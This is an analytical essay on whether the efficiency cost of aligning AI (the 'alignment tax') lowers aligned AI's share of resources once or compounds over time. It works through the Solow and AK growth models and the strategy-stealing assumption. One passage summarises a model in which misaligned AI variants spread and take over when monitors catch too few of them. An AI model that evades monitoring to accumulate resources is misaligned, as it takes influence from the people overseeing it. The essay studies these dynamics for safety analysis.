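# Whether an efficiency penalty on aligned AI compounds or only lowers output once

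## What is the penalty, and why does it matter whether it compounds?

An aligned AI does what its principals (the people or organisations it acts for) want, while an unaligned AI pursues other ends. To align a system, developers may have to train it for longer, check its work, or rule out some profitable methods, and the system may then produce less than an unaligned one would from the same chips and electricity. The penalty, τ (the Greek letter tau), is that proportional loss of efficiency. The AI safety literature usually calls it the alignment tax. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site, defines the alignment tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI.

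Suppose two companies each run 1,000 identical chips. The first company's AI completes 100 engineering designs a day. The second company uses the same AI but sets aside a fifth of its chips to check every design for hidden faults, so it completes 80. Its penalty, τ, is 0.2.

Other writers, such as the alignment researcher Jan Leike in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, measure the same loss in extra computing. If a model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing per answer, which Leike counts as a tax of 100%. The same chips yield half as many answers, so τ is 0.5. In general, a tax of T in extra computing corresponds to τ = T/(1 + T), so the second company above, with a τ of 0.2, would need 25% more chips to catch up.

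A penalty can reduce output, saving, or research, or it can cause a delay, for example when an aligned system reaches the market months after its rival.

Losing a fifth of output may be tolerable if that is the whole loss, because the aligned side would stay somewhat smaller but grow just as fast. If the penalty also slows the aligned side's growth, the shortfall compounds every year, and even a small penalty eventually leaves that side with almost nothing by comparison. In the slides *Scalable AI control*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) asked for aligned versions of whatever AI designs actually work, each nearly as efficient as the original and remaining so as the underlying ingredients improve. That last condition rules out a τ that rises over time, but it leaves open whether a constant τ of 0.2 could still produce a widening gap in resources.

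Whether the penalty compounds also matters for policy. The EA Forum page credits Christiano with two approaches to the tax. One is to find ways to accept it, for example by persuading companies or helping them to coordinate, and the other is to reduce it. Accepting the tax is much easier to defend if it does not grow over time.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In a later essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) makes the case for caring about relative growth. He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. One might then hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources would go to things humans like.

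The researcher Jessica Taylor gave the argument for this hope. If the humans are divided into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, and every group acquires influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, the world contains 100 equal players. By symmetry, each can expect 1% of the final influence, so the 99 human groups together can expect 99%.

The strategy-stealing assumption makes the players equal. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that gains it a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later how to use the influence, since they do not yet know what they will want. The aligned AI looks for good strategies in the way the unaligned AI would, but the humans get the influence it gains. It does not have to take anything from its opponent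 or even watch it, and the term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory.

Christiano does not prove the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail, the most important being a failure to align AI at all. In the discussion below the essay, Lukas Finnveden sorted these failures into categories. Some goals are easier to pursue than others because progress towards them is easier to check. Some groups can gain by threatening to destroy things, which breaks Taylor's argument because that argument requires a fixed total to divide. Humans also want things besides influence, such as staying alive. An efficiency penalty is a narrower problem than any of these. Christiano says in the same discussion that alignment is supposed to supply a procedure that works as well as the unaligned one, and τ measures how far it falls short.

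Another commenter, Rohin Shah, agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep their 99%. Shah was less sure how the world would get there, since the scenarios that usually cause worry have unaligned AI getting most of the resources. The share humans would start with is therefore an open question, separate from what happens to it afterwards.

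Taylor's symmetry has to last for the whole contest. If the human groups' resources grow by 3% a year and the AI's by 5%, the 100 players are equal only on the first day. Having 98 allies doesn't make any human group grow faster, so the humans' greater numbers only delay the point when the AI has more resources than all of them combined.

A recent formal result shows how little it takes. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share x of resources to humans and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants then spread if and only if

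σq < x

that is, if the expected sanction is smaller than what the aligned variants give up. Suppose aligned variants leave 5% to humans. Monitors who catch half of the misaligned variants and take a fifth of their resources impose an expected loss of 10%, which is enough. If the monitors catch only one in five, the expected loss is 4%, and the misaligned variants take over.

If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. With the first set of numbers, Mohseni's formula then puts the tipping point at one half, so misaligned variants die out if their share of the population is below that and prevail if it is above. The penalty in this model is a gift of resources to humans rather than an efficiency loss, although it works in the same way. More importantly, Mohseni assumes that keeping more resources means growing faster, and the dispute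 is over whether an economy behaves like that.

### Level effects and growth effects

Some terms from economics are needed here. Output, Y, is what an economy (or one side of it) produces in a year. Capital, K, is the stock of equipment that produces it, which for AI means chips, data centres, power plants and robots. The saving rate, s, is the fraction of output that the owners reinvest in new capital. Depreciation, δ, is the fraction of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The growth rate, g, is the proportional increase per year. These quantities fit together by simple accounting:

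yearly change in capital = sY − δK

Suppose a side has 1,000 units of capital, produces 500 units of output, saves 20% of that output, and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation. It invests 100 and loses 50, so its capital grows by 5%. A penalty of τ = 0.2 on output reduces what the same capital produces to 400. Investment falls to 80, depreciation is still 50, and capital grows by 3%.

In the first year, a penalty on output is also a penalty on growth. Whether growth stays lower after that depends on the economic model. The difference in growth rates fades in the Solow model, where each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, but it is permanent in the AK model, where output stays proportional to capital.

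*On the mechanics of economic development* (Lucas, 1988) gives the standard names for the two outcomes, level effects and growth effects. Both refer to a balanced growth path, along which each quantity grows at a constant rate. A level effect raises or lowers the path without changing the growth rate, while a growth effect changes the rate.

The difference is easiest to see on a chart with a logarithmic scale. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Uneven development on a global scale* explains that equal vertical distances on such a scale represent equal ratios, and a straight line means a constant growth rate. If unaligned AI's output grows at a constant rate, its line is straight and rising. Under a level effect, the aligned side's line drops below it and then runs parallel. Under a growth effect, the aligned side's line rises less steeply, so the gap keeps widening.

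On an ordinary scale, a level effect can look like a growing penalty. Suppose two sides start with outputs of 100 and 80 and both grow at 5% a year, compounded continuously. After 50 years they produce about 1,218 and 975. The gap has widened from 20 to more than 240, but this is still a level effect because the smaller side still produces 80% of what the larger one does. If both start at 100 and one grows at 3% instead of 5%, it produces about 448 after 50 years, or 37% of the other's output, and the percentage is still falling.

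It may also be hard to tell a one-time loss from a compounding one while it is happening. Lucas considers removing an inefficiency that had lowered an economy's output by 5%. If the gain is spread over ten years, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, and then the extra growth stops. Similarly, a 5% penalty that arrived gradually over a decade would look like a compounding one for the whole decade, so a few years of slower growth on the aligned side would not show whether the penalty compounds.

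### From a growth gap to a resource share

Let R be the aligned side's resources divided by the unaligned side's, and let Δg be the unaligned side's growth rate minus the aligned side's. If both growth rates are constant, each side's resources follow an exponential curve, and dividing one curve by the other gives

R(t) = R(0) exp(−Δg·t)

The aligned side's resource share, meaning its fraction of the total, is then

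share = R/(1 + R)

In Christiano's case, R(0) = 99/1 = 99, which gives a share of 99%. The table compares a one-time loss of 20% of the aligned side's resources with a growth gap of two percentage points, as in the first-year example above.

| Years | Aligned share after a one-time 20% loss | Aligned share with a lasting two-point growth gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 97.3% |
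| 100 | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| 200 | 98.8% | 64.5% |
| 300 | 98.8% | 19.7% |
| 400 | 98.8% | 3.2% |

The one-time loss has little effect, because a side that starts 99 times larger is still 79 times larger afterwards. The growth gap does less harm at first and far more later. The two sides become equal after ln R(0)/Δg years, which here is about 230, but the date depends on how fast the economy grows. If AI made growth ten times faster and the gap widened in proportion, to 20 percentage points, they would become equal after 23 years.

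When Δg changes over time, the exponent is the running total of the yearly gaps. If the gap shrinks fast enough for that total to approach a limit, R settles at a constant and the penalty has only a level effect. If the total grows without limit, R goes to zero. Lucas's gap of half a percentage point a year for ten years adds up to 0.05, a loss or gain of about 5% that doesn't grow after the ten years end.

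### How large a one-time loss can be

Christiano's essay contains a claim of this kind. Some people care less about the distant future and will spend their resources on nearer things. Christiano accepts that this may give unaligned AI a "one-time advantage" in influencing the long-term future, if the AI cares about it more, but says that it does not change the basic dynamics.

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, called this "too glib". Dai argued that people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long term much more weight, in which case even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could deprive humanity of much of the potential value of the universe. Christiano agreed that people might fail to understand or care about the long-term future, and added that AI would give them new ways to damage it, for instance by handing their resources to an unaligned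 AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

The share formula supports Dai on how large a one-time loss can be. Suppose the humans in the 99% case devote a tenth of their resources to the long-term future and the AI devotes everything. The humans then commit 9.9 units to the AI's 1, and their share of long-term influence is 91%. If they devote only a hundredth, they commit 0.99 units and their share is just under 50%. Devoting a hundredth instead of everything reduces their share as much as 230 years of the two-point growth gap would.

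Dai also doubted that the advantage would come only once. Human values may be inconsistent over time, so that people who plan to save for the long term change their minds when it is time to save. If they do this every year, they fall further behind each time.

The same doubt arises in economics. People who care less about the future generally save less, which might reduce their resources once or slow their growth permanently. In the standard model that Lucas reviews, a thrifty society ends up richer than an impatient one but grows no faster, which would make Christiano's "one-time" correct. In an AK economy, the impatient society would fall further behind every year.

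## Why does the penalty lower output only once in the Solow model?

In the first-year example above, a penalty of 20% reduced the growth of the aligned side's capital from 5% to 3%. In the Solow model, that gap of two percentage points closes on its own. The American economist Robert Solow set out the model in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), in response to an older theory in which production needed capital and labour in fixed proportions. The older theory implied growing unemployment or prolonged inflation if the two grew at different rates. Solow instead let firms vary the amount of capital per worker, and this flexibility eventually stops a penalty from slowing growth.

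The Australian economist Trevor Swan developed the same model independently and published it ten months later (Dimand and Spencer, 2008, *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*). The explanation below uses his diagram of the model.

### Two separate economies

Suppose aligned AI runs one economy and unaligned AI runs another, with no trade, lending or migration between them. Each has its own capital and its own workers. Output in each is

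Y = (1 − τ) K^α (AL)^(1−α)

L is the amount of labour and A is the level of technology, measured by how much it multiplies each worker's effort. Economists call AL effective labour. The penalty τ is zero in the unaligned economy. The exponent α is the capital share, which is about one third according to Acemoglu's MIT lecture slides, *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024).

The exponents on capital and effective labour add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26% when α is 1/3. *The Solow Model* (Whelan, 2021) gives the example of a firm with ten workers, which would probably like ten computers and might benefit from a few spares, but would gain little from more. The penalty doesn't alter this pattern, since it removes the same fraction of output however much capital there is.

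Capital changes according to the accounting rule from the previous section:

dK/dt = sY − δK

The left-hand side is the rate at which capital is changing. Population grows at rate n and technology at rate g. For now, both economies have the same s, δ, n and g and the same amount of effective labour, so they differ only in τ. Solow takes the saving rate as given and does not try to explain why people save what they do.

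### Why investment and depreciation balance

The simplest case has no growth in population or technology. Depreciation is proportional to capital, so each additional unit of capital adds the same amount of depreciation. Investment is a fixed fraction of output, and each additional unit of capital adds less output than the one before, so it also adds less investment. When the capital stock is small, investment exceeds depreciation and the stock grows. It stops growing when all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital. A capital stock that starts above this level shrinks back to it.

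A penalty lowers investment by the fraction τ at every level of capital. Investment and depreciation then balance at a smaller capital stock. The economy eventually stops growing with or without the penalty, but the penalty leaves it at a lower level of output.

When population and technology are growing, investment has more to do. As Acemoglu explains, it must replace worn-out capital, equip the additional workers, and keep pace with improving technology. Capital per unit of effective labour stays constant when

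sY = (n + g + δ)K

Suppose that population grows by 1% a year and technology by 2%. With depreciation at 5%, n + g + δ is 8%. In the earlier example both sides had 1,000 units of capital and saved 20% of output, so each needs to invest 80 units for capital to keep pace with effective labour. The unaligned side produces 500 and invests 100. Its capital grows by 5% while its effective labour grows by only 3%, so there is less and less labour per unit of capital, and capital growth slows towards 3%. The aligned side produces 400 and invests exactly 80, so its capital grows at a steady 3%. The two-point gap in the first year came from temporarily faster growth on the unaligned side.

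Swan's diagram shows why both economies end up growing at the same rate. Dimand and Spencer describe how Swan plotted growth rates against the ratio of output to capital, Y/K. In the version used here, capital grows at a rate of s(Y/K) − δ, so a higher ratio means faster growth of capital. If capital grows faster than effective labour, diminishing returns push the ratio down, and if it grows more slowly, the ratio rises. The ratio settles where the two growth rates are equal:

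Y/K = (n + g + δ)/s

With the numbers above, this is 0.08/0.2, or 0.4. The unaligned economy starts at 0.5 and drifts down to 0.4, where the aligned economy already is.

This formula does not contain τ. In the long run, a unit of capital produces as much output in the penalised economy as in the unpenalised one, because the penalised economy has accumulated less capital and so has more labour per unit of capital. Both economies also save the same fraction of output, so their capital grows at the same rate. That rate is n + g, the growth rate of population plus that of technology, and the penalty affects neither.

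### How large the lasting gap is

The aligned economy still produces less. To find out how much less, it helps to rearrange the production function as Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, does. Dividing both sides by Y^α and solving for Y gives

Y = (1 − τ)^(1/(1−α)) · (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) · AL

The middle term contains the capital–output ratio, K/Y, which depends in the long run on the saving rate and not on productivity, as Jones points out. It is therefore the same in both economies, and so is AL. When one side's output is divided by the other's, both terms cancel:

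aligned output / unaligned output = (1 − τ)^(1/(1−α))

With a penalty of 10% and a capital share of 1/3, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 0.854, so a direct loss of 10% becomes a lasting loss of about 15%.

The additional loss comes from capital accumulation. Producing 10% less means investing 10% less, which eventually leaves about 10% less capital. With α at 1/3, that lowers output by a further 3.3% or so, which reduces investment again and eventually lowers output by roughly another 1.1%. Each loss in the Solow model is a third of the size of the one before, so the total loss levels off at about one and a half times the original.

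The multiplier is larger when capital's share of output is larger. *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (Mankiw, Romer and Weil, 1990) adds human capital, the skills people acquire through education, as a second kind of capital that an economy builds up by investing. If physical and human capital each have an exponent of 1/3, the exponent on (1 − τ) becomes 3 and the ratio falls to 0.729, so the same 10% penalty lowers output by 27%. This is still a level effect, but the loss would be far larger if capital's share were near one, as some economists expect under full automation.

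A gap in saving works in a similar way. Suppose the aligned economy has no efficiency penalty but saves a smaller fraction of its output, s′ instead of s. Its long-run capital–output ratio is lower in the proportion s′/s, and the rearranged production function gives

output ratio = (s′/s)^(α/(1−α))

If one economy saves 18% of output and another saves 20%, the ratio of their long-run incomes per person is 0.9^0.5, or 0.949. Mankiw and colleagues express the same result as an elasticity: a 1% change in the saving rate changes long-run income per person by about 0.5%.

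Saving 10% less therefore lowers output by about 5%, while a 10% efficiency penalty lowers it by about 15%. Both reduce investment and leave the capital stock about 15% smaller, but the efficiency penalty also takes 10% of output directly (0.9 × 0.949 ≈ 0.854). So it matters whether a resource share refers to output or to capital, such as chips and power plants, because saving less reduces capital by more than it reduces output.

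Some costs of alignment could either reduce production directly or use up part of what is produced. Solow shows that an income tax at rate t reduces the effective saving rate from s to s(1 − t) if the government spends all the proceeds on consumption. Suppose an aligned economy produces as efficiently as its rival but spends a tenth of its output on oversight that adds nothing to production. Its total output is eventually 5% lower than its rival's. After paying for the oversight, it has 15% less to consume or invest, the same as if the penalty had reduced production directly.

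In this model, people who repeatedly fail to save as planned would fall further and further behind, as Dai worries, only if their saving rate kept dropping. A low but steady saving rate leaves them a fixed proportion behind.

### How long the adjustment takes

The economy closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each year. Mankiw and colleagues derive the speed for an economy near its long-run path. Without human capital, it is

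speed of convergence = (1 − α)(n + g + δ)

The second factor is the rate at which old capital becomes less important as it wears out and effective labour grows. The first factor is smaller when the capital share is larger. Returns to capital then diminish more slowly, so an economy with too much or too little capital takes longer to reach its steady state.

With n + g + δ at 8% and α at 1/3, the speed is 5.3% a year, and half of the adjustment takes about 13 years. Mankiw and colleagues use 6% in their example, which gives a speed of 4% and a half-life of about 17 years. Adding human capital with a share of 1/3 doubles the half-life to about 35 years. Equipment that wears out quickly shortens the adjustment. If depreciation were 25% a year, with population and technology growing as before, half of the adjustment would take less than four years.

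The penalised economy grows more slowly during the adjustment. The table compares two economies that were identical and growing steadily until one incurred a 10% penalty, using the 13-year half-life.

| Years since the penalty began | Aligned output as a share of unaligned output | Gap in output growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 88.9% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 88.1% | 0.16 |
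| 25 | 86.6% | 0.08 |
| 50 | 85.7% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 85.4% | 0.00 |

Over the first ten years, the aligned economy grows more slowly than the other by an average of 0.21 percentage points a year. Someone who had only those ten years of data and assumed that this difference would continue would expect the aligned economy's output to be 73% of the other's after a century and 48% after three centuries. In the model, it is about 85% at both dates.

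A better test would be whether the gap in growth rates is shrinking, but that is hard to see when the gap is so small. Jones reports that income per person in the United States grew by an average of 2.5% a year from 1950 to 1973, 1.8% from 1973 to 1995, and 2.1% from 1995 to 2007. Swings of that size could easily hide a decline in the gap from 0.27 to 0.16 percentage points.

The difference in growth rates is easier to see when both economies are young and growing fast. In the example with a 20% penalty, the unaligned side's capital at first grows two percentage points faster than the aligned side's. This difference shrinks to about 0.9 points after 13 years and about 0.4 after 26. The aligned side's output eventually falls from 80% of the unaligned side's to about 72%.

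### What the result assumes

Solow begins by saying that "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true", and that we should worry about the assumptions to which the conclusions are sensitive. For the one-time loss, the most important assumption is that returns to capital keep diminishing. Solow gives an example in which they do not diminish enough, because capital can produce some output without any labour. If the economy is productive and saves enough, capital per worker then rises without limit. Long-run growth depends on saving and productivity in this case, so a penalty on output would lower the growth rate permanently.

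The model also assumes that each side owns its fixed factor, labour. Labour is fixed in the sense that investment cannot increase it, though it may grow for other reasons. The long-run formula includes each side's effective labour but not its starting capital. Solow shows that an economy approaches the same balanced path from any positive amount of starting capital.

A large head start in capital therefore does not last in this model. Suppose that humans with aligned AI begin with 99% of the world's capital but only half of its labour. With a penalty of 10%, their output ends up at 0.854 times the other side's, or 46% of the total. To keep an output share near 99%, they would also need 99% of the labour. Similarly, a one-time loss of capital that leaves τ unchanged does no lasting harm, because the economy rebuilds what it lost.

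An unaligned AI with no workers of its own would produce nothing, because the production function multiplies capital by labour. It would have to hire people or build machines that replace them. If it hired from the same workforce as the aligned side, the two economies would compete for labour and probably for capital, so they would no longer be separate.

The fixed factor can be something other than labour, such as land. Dimand and Spencer note that Solow's version of the model leaves out scarce land, while Swan's includes it. If machines can do all the work but production still needs land or another natural resource, the economy is equivalent to a Solow model with land in place of labour, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) show in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Each side's long-run position would then depend on how much land it owned.

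The penalty also has to stay constant for it to lower output only once. If aligned AI's relative efficiency, 1 − τ, fell by 0.5% a year, the aligned economy's long-run growth would be 0.75 percentage points lower for as long as the decline continued. The additional quarter of a point comes from slower capital accumulation, which also adds to the loss from a one-time penalty. If τ instead rose from 10% to 20% and stayed there, growth would slow temporarily a second time, and the output ratio would settle at 0.716.

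Finally, both economies have to receive the same technological progress. Acemoglu calls it a "major assumption" of the model that technology is free and available to everyone, and comparisons between economies depend heavily on it. McQuinn and Whelan, in *Solow (1956) as a Model of Cross Country Growth Dynamics*, point out that the model takes technology as given, so it predicts output per worker only once someone has specified how technology behaves. The two economies therefore grow at the same rate partly by assumption. Solow's argument shows that a constant penalty on output does not change the growth rate, but it can't show that economies using aligned and unaligned AI would have equally fast technological progress.

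The aligned side can get improvements later than its rival without falling further behind over time. If it receives every improvement five years late and technology grows at 2% a year, its technology is always about 10% behind. If technology grew at 20% a year, the same lag would leave it 63% behind, but that percentage would still be constant.

A lower rate of technological progress reduces output by a growing proportion over time. Suppose that technology improves by 2% a year on the unaligned side and by 1.5% on the aligned side, perhaps because aligned developers reject some of the methods that their rivals discover. Each economy still converges to its own balanced path, but the paths diverge because one economy grows at n + 2% and the other at n + 1.5%. After 100 years the aligned side's technology is 61% as advanced as the other's, and after 300 years it is 22% as advanced. The aligned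 side's relative output falls in the same proportion, apart from a small one-time gain that arises because slower progress leaves it with slightly more capital relative to its output. Whelan similarly argues that raising the saving rate once boosts growth only temporarily, while faster productivity growth can raise it permanently. An alignment penalty of half a percentage point on technological progress would eventually reduce output by more than a one-time penalty of 10% or even 50%, because diminishing returns to capital do not close a gap in technology.

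## Why does the same penalty compound in the AK model?

In the Solow model, growth recovers because the penalised economy ends up with more labour for each unit of capital. The AK model has no such compensation, because output depends on capital alone:

Y = (1 − τ)AK

A is now the output one unit of capital produces in a year without a penalty. In the previous section it was the technology that multiplies labour. Trammell and Korinek describe A, for an economy in which machines can do all the work, as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, however many there are already.

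### What the penalty does to growth

Substituting this into the accounting rule, dK/dt = sY − δK, and dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output:

g = s(1 − τ)A − δ

The formula does not contain K. A large economy grows as fast as a small one, so accumulating capital does not slow growth down, and nothing closes the gap between two economies with different penalties. Suppose again that aligned and unaligned AI run separate economies with the same saving rate and depreciation. The gap between their growth rates is

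Δg = sτA

in the first year and in every year after it.

Suppose each side has 1,000 units of capital, A is 0.5, s is 0.3 and δ is 0.05. The unaligned side produces 500 units, invests 150 and loses 50 to depreciation, so its capital grows by 10%. With a 10% penalty, the aligned side produces 450, invests 135 and also loses 50, so its capital grows by 8.5%.

The 10% penalty reduces growth by 15% because it lowers output but not depreciation. The first 50 units of investment only replace worn-out capital, so the 15 units lost to the penalty all come out of the 100 that would have added to the stock. If depreciation were 10%, growth would fall from 5% to 3.5%, a reduction of 30%. The gap between the two sides would still be 1.5 percentage points, so the depreciation rate does not affect their resource shares.

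If both sides start with equal capital, the aligned side holds about 18% of the total after 100 years and 5% after 200. If it starts with 99%, as in Christiano's example, the two sides become equal after about 306 years. A higher A shortens that time. If machines could build machines ten times as fast, the gap in growth rates would be 15 percentage points and the sides would be equal after 31 years.

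The amount of growth still to come matters as much as the number of years. In the original example, the ratio of aligned to unaligned capital halves every 46 years, while the unaligned economy grows about a hundredfold. If growth then ended for both sides, perhaps because some essential resource ran out, the penalty would have halved the ratio but would not lower it further.

The aligned side could cancel the penalty's effect on growth by saving more. If it reinvested a third of its output instead of 30%, its growth would return to 10%, and it would have 300 units left to consume in the first year, compared with its rival's 350. But this works only if the rival consumes some of its output, because the aligned side can't save a larger share than an unaligned AI that reinvests everything.

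Starting capital also has a more lasting effect in the AK model than in the Solow model, where an economy that loses a fifth of its capital eventually rebuilds it. An AK economy grows from the lower base at the same rate as before, so it stays a fifth smaller than it would have been. With no penalty and equal saving, humans who began with 99% of the capital would keep 99%, however little of the world's labour they had. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* makes a similar point about countries, whose relative incomes per person stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person once capital can replace labour. The AK model therefore supports the strategy-stealing assumption better than the Solow model if there is no penalty, and worse if there is one.

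### What "capital" has to include

Output was already proportional to capital in some growth theories of the 1940s, before Solow's model. Economists revived the idea in the 1980s with a broader definition of capital. In the model in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (Romer 1986), the basic form of capital is knowledge. Firms cannot perfectly patent knowledge or keep it secret, so one firm's investment also helps the others. An extra unit of knowledge may even add more output than the one before, and growth stays bounded only because research has diminishing returns.

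*Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (Rebelo, 1990) showed that lasting growth doesn't need increasing returns. Its simplest model is the linear one above, with a single stock of capital that combines equipment and human skills. Economists usually dismissed that model because it seemed to leave out labour and land. Rebelo answered that growth requires only a "core" of capital goods that people can produce without using, directly or indirectly, anything they cannot accumulate. The saving rate must then include investment in skills as well as equipment.

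In an automated economy, the core might consist of robots, chips, power plants and the factories that make them. If the chip factories needed human technicians to run, these goods would no longer form a core. The same would be true if the factories were automated but depended on a component that only humans could make.

Goods outside the core can still depend on labour or land. In Rebelo's main model, one sector makes capital goods using only capital, and another makes consumption goods using capital and land. The productivity of the consumption sector affects how much people consume but not how fast the economy grows. Suppose that aligned AI is 10% less productive than unaligned AI at treating patients but equally good at building robots. The aligned side would have less medical care than its rival by the same proportion every year, and its robots would multiply just as fast. A penalty compounds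 in this model only if it affects the production of capital.

Rebelo derives this result for taxes. A tax on investment has the same effect on growth as a fall in A, while a tax on consumption has only a level effect. An income tax lowers growth because it falls on investment as well as consumption. Rebelo assumes the government spends the revenue on things that affect neither private production nor the value people get from extra consumption. The tax is therefore a pure loss for private producers, much like an alignment penalty.

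The penalty slows growth less if it applies to only part of the core. In an extended version of the model, equipment and skills each help produce the other, and the return on investment depends on a weighted average of productivity in the two activities. With equal weights, a 10% penalty on making goods and equipment reduces the return before depreciation by about 5%. If people could acquire skills without equipment, as Lucas assumed, the penalty would not affect long-run growth.

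The penalty also compounds if people choose how much to save. In Rebelo's linear model, the growth rate equals the net return on capital minus people's rate of impatience, divided by a number that measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. With a net return of 45%, impatience of 5% and a divisor of 4, growth is 10% and people save 30% of output, as in the example above. A 10% penalty lowers the net return to 40% and growth to 8.75%. People respond by saving slightly more, so growth falls by 1.25 percentage points rather than the 1.5 it would fall if the saving rate stayed fixed.

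### A floor under the return to capital

Returns to capital can diminish for a long time without ending growth. The marginal product of capital is the output that one more unit of capital adds. The economists Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli (1990), whose work Rebelo discusses, studied economies in which the marginal product keeps falling but never drops below some positive floor. If the floor is m, the growth rate of capital eventually approaches

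s(1 − τ)m − δ

provided that this is greater than zero. The penalty then opens a permanent gap of sτm, just as in the AK model.

The simplest economy with a floor is one where machines can replace workers completely:

Y = (1 − τ)(AK + BL)

B is the output of one worker. An extra machine adds the same amount of output whether or not there is a worker to operate it. Labour still produces something, but it contributes a shrinking share of output as machines multiply, and the economy comes to resemble the AK model.

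The table uses the earlier values of s, A and δ, and a penalty of 10%. Each side starts with 1,000 units of capital and enough workers to produce another 500 units of output before any penalty. The number of workers and their productivity stay constant.

| Years | Growth of unaligned capital | Growth of aligned capital | Gap (percentage points) | Aligned share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 22.0% | 3.0 | 50% |
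| 10 | 12.8% | 11.5% | 1.3 | 46% |
| 20 | 10.9% | 9.6% | 1.3 | 43% |
| 30 | 10.3% | 8.9% | 1.4 | 39% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1.5 | 19% |

The gap in growth rates more than halves in the first ten years, a decline that could easily be mistaken for the one in the Solow model. It then rises again and settles at 1.5 percentage points. A shrinking gap is therefore not enough to show that a penalty has only a level effect, because the gap might stop shrinking before it reaches zero.

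Machines do not have to be perfect substitutes for workers. Trammell and Korinek use a more general production function, in which the elasticity of substitution, ε, can take any positive value. (It measures how easily one input replaces another.) Dividing that function by K gives output per unit of capital, before any penalty:

Y/K = [aA^ρ + (1 − a)(BL/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

The weight a, between zero and one, measures how important capital is in production. As capital accumulates, BL/K shrinks towards zero. If the elasticity is above one, ρ is positive, so the labour term goes to zero and output per unit of capital approaches a floor of a^(1/ρ)·A. If the elasticity is below one, ρ is negative, so the labour term grows without limit and output per unit of capital falls to zero. An elasticity of exactly one gives the production function of the previous section, which has no floor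 either.

An elasticity above one guarantees a floor, but the floor may be too low to keep growth going. If a is 1/2, A is 1, s and δ are as before, and BL doesn't grow, perfect substitution gives a floor of 0.5 and long-run growth of 10%. With an elasticity of 2, the floor is 0.25 and growth is 2.5%, and a 10% penalty reduces that growth to 1.75%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the floor is 0.125. Investment eventually falls to the level of depreciation and growth stops, so the penalty lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

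In a narrow range between these cases, the penalty determines whether an economy keeps growing. At an elasticity of 1.65, the unaligned economy can grow indefinitely by accumulating capital, but an economy with a 10% penalty cannot. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity at no more than one, so AI would need to make machines much better substitutes for people before capital accumulation alone could sustain growth.

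### Is constant returns too convenient an assumption?

Solow (1994) objected in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* that the AK model requires exactly constant returns to capital. If returns diminish even slightly, accumulating capital cannot sustain growth forever, and if they increase even slightly, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Solow wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect returns to fall exactly between the two.

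In Solow's example of slightly increasing returns, output is proportional to K^1.05, so 20% more capital yields a bit more than 21% more output. This departure from constant returns might be too small to detect in real data. If the economy invests a tenth of its output and its capital is worth about one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years, though Solow doesn't take the date literally. By the same formula, a 10% penalty would delay infinite output to about 222 years. The unpenalized side would get there first, so the aligned side's share would fall to zero by year 200. Slightly increasing returns thus make the penalty even more damaging than in the AK model.

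If returns to capital diminish slightly, the penalty again lowers the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate, but the loss is large and builds slowly. The next table shows the aligned economy's output as a percentage of the unaligned economy's. The two were identical until the aligned one incurred a 10% penalty, and investment initially equals 8% of capital, as in the previous section.

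| Exponent on capital | After 100 years | After 300 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48% | 23% | 12% |
| 1 (AK model) | 40% | 8% | 0% |

With an exponent of 0.95, the penalty eventually stops slowing growth, but by then the aligned side has lost 88% of its relative output. Over a century, the result is much closer to the AK model than to the Solow model with a capital share of one third, so Solow's objection gives little reassurance for that period, even though it is decisive for the very long run.

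The floor condition partly answers the objection. Returns to capital can diminish for centuries as long as they level off high enough, and a range of elasticities allows this. But the argument still assumes that returns stay at that level afterward. If the machine term in AK + BL were AK^0.95 instead, returns would keep falling toward zero as capital grew.

A better defence is that capital would have constant returns, without any coincidence, if machines could make everything that production requires. The owners could then build a second copy of the whole economy, which should produce as much as the original. The 1956 Solow model already assumes that doubling every input doubles output. This defence also assumes that investment can double every input, including those that people now supply.

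Solow said that if there were strong evidence for the model, it would be worth looking for "some convincing reason" why returns should be constant. Complete automation would be such a reason, unless production still depended on land or another natural resource. Whether AI would remove every such limit is an empirical question.

### Does saving less put humans behind once or every year?

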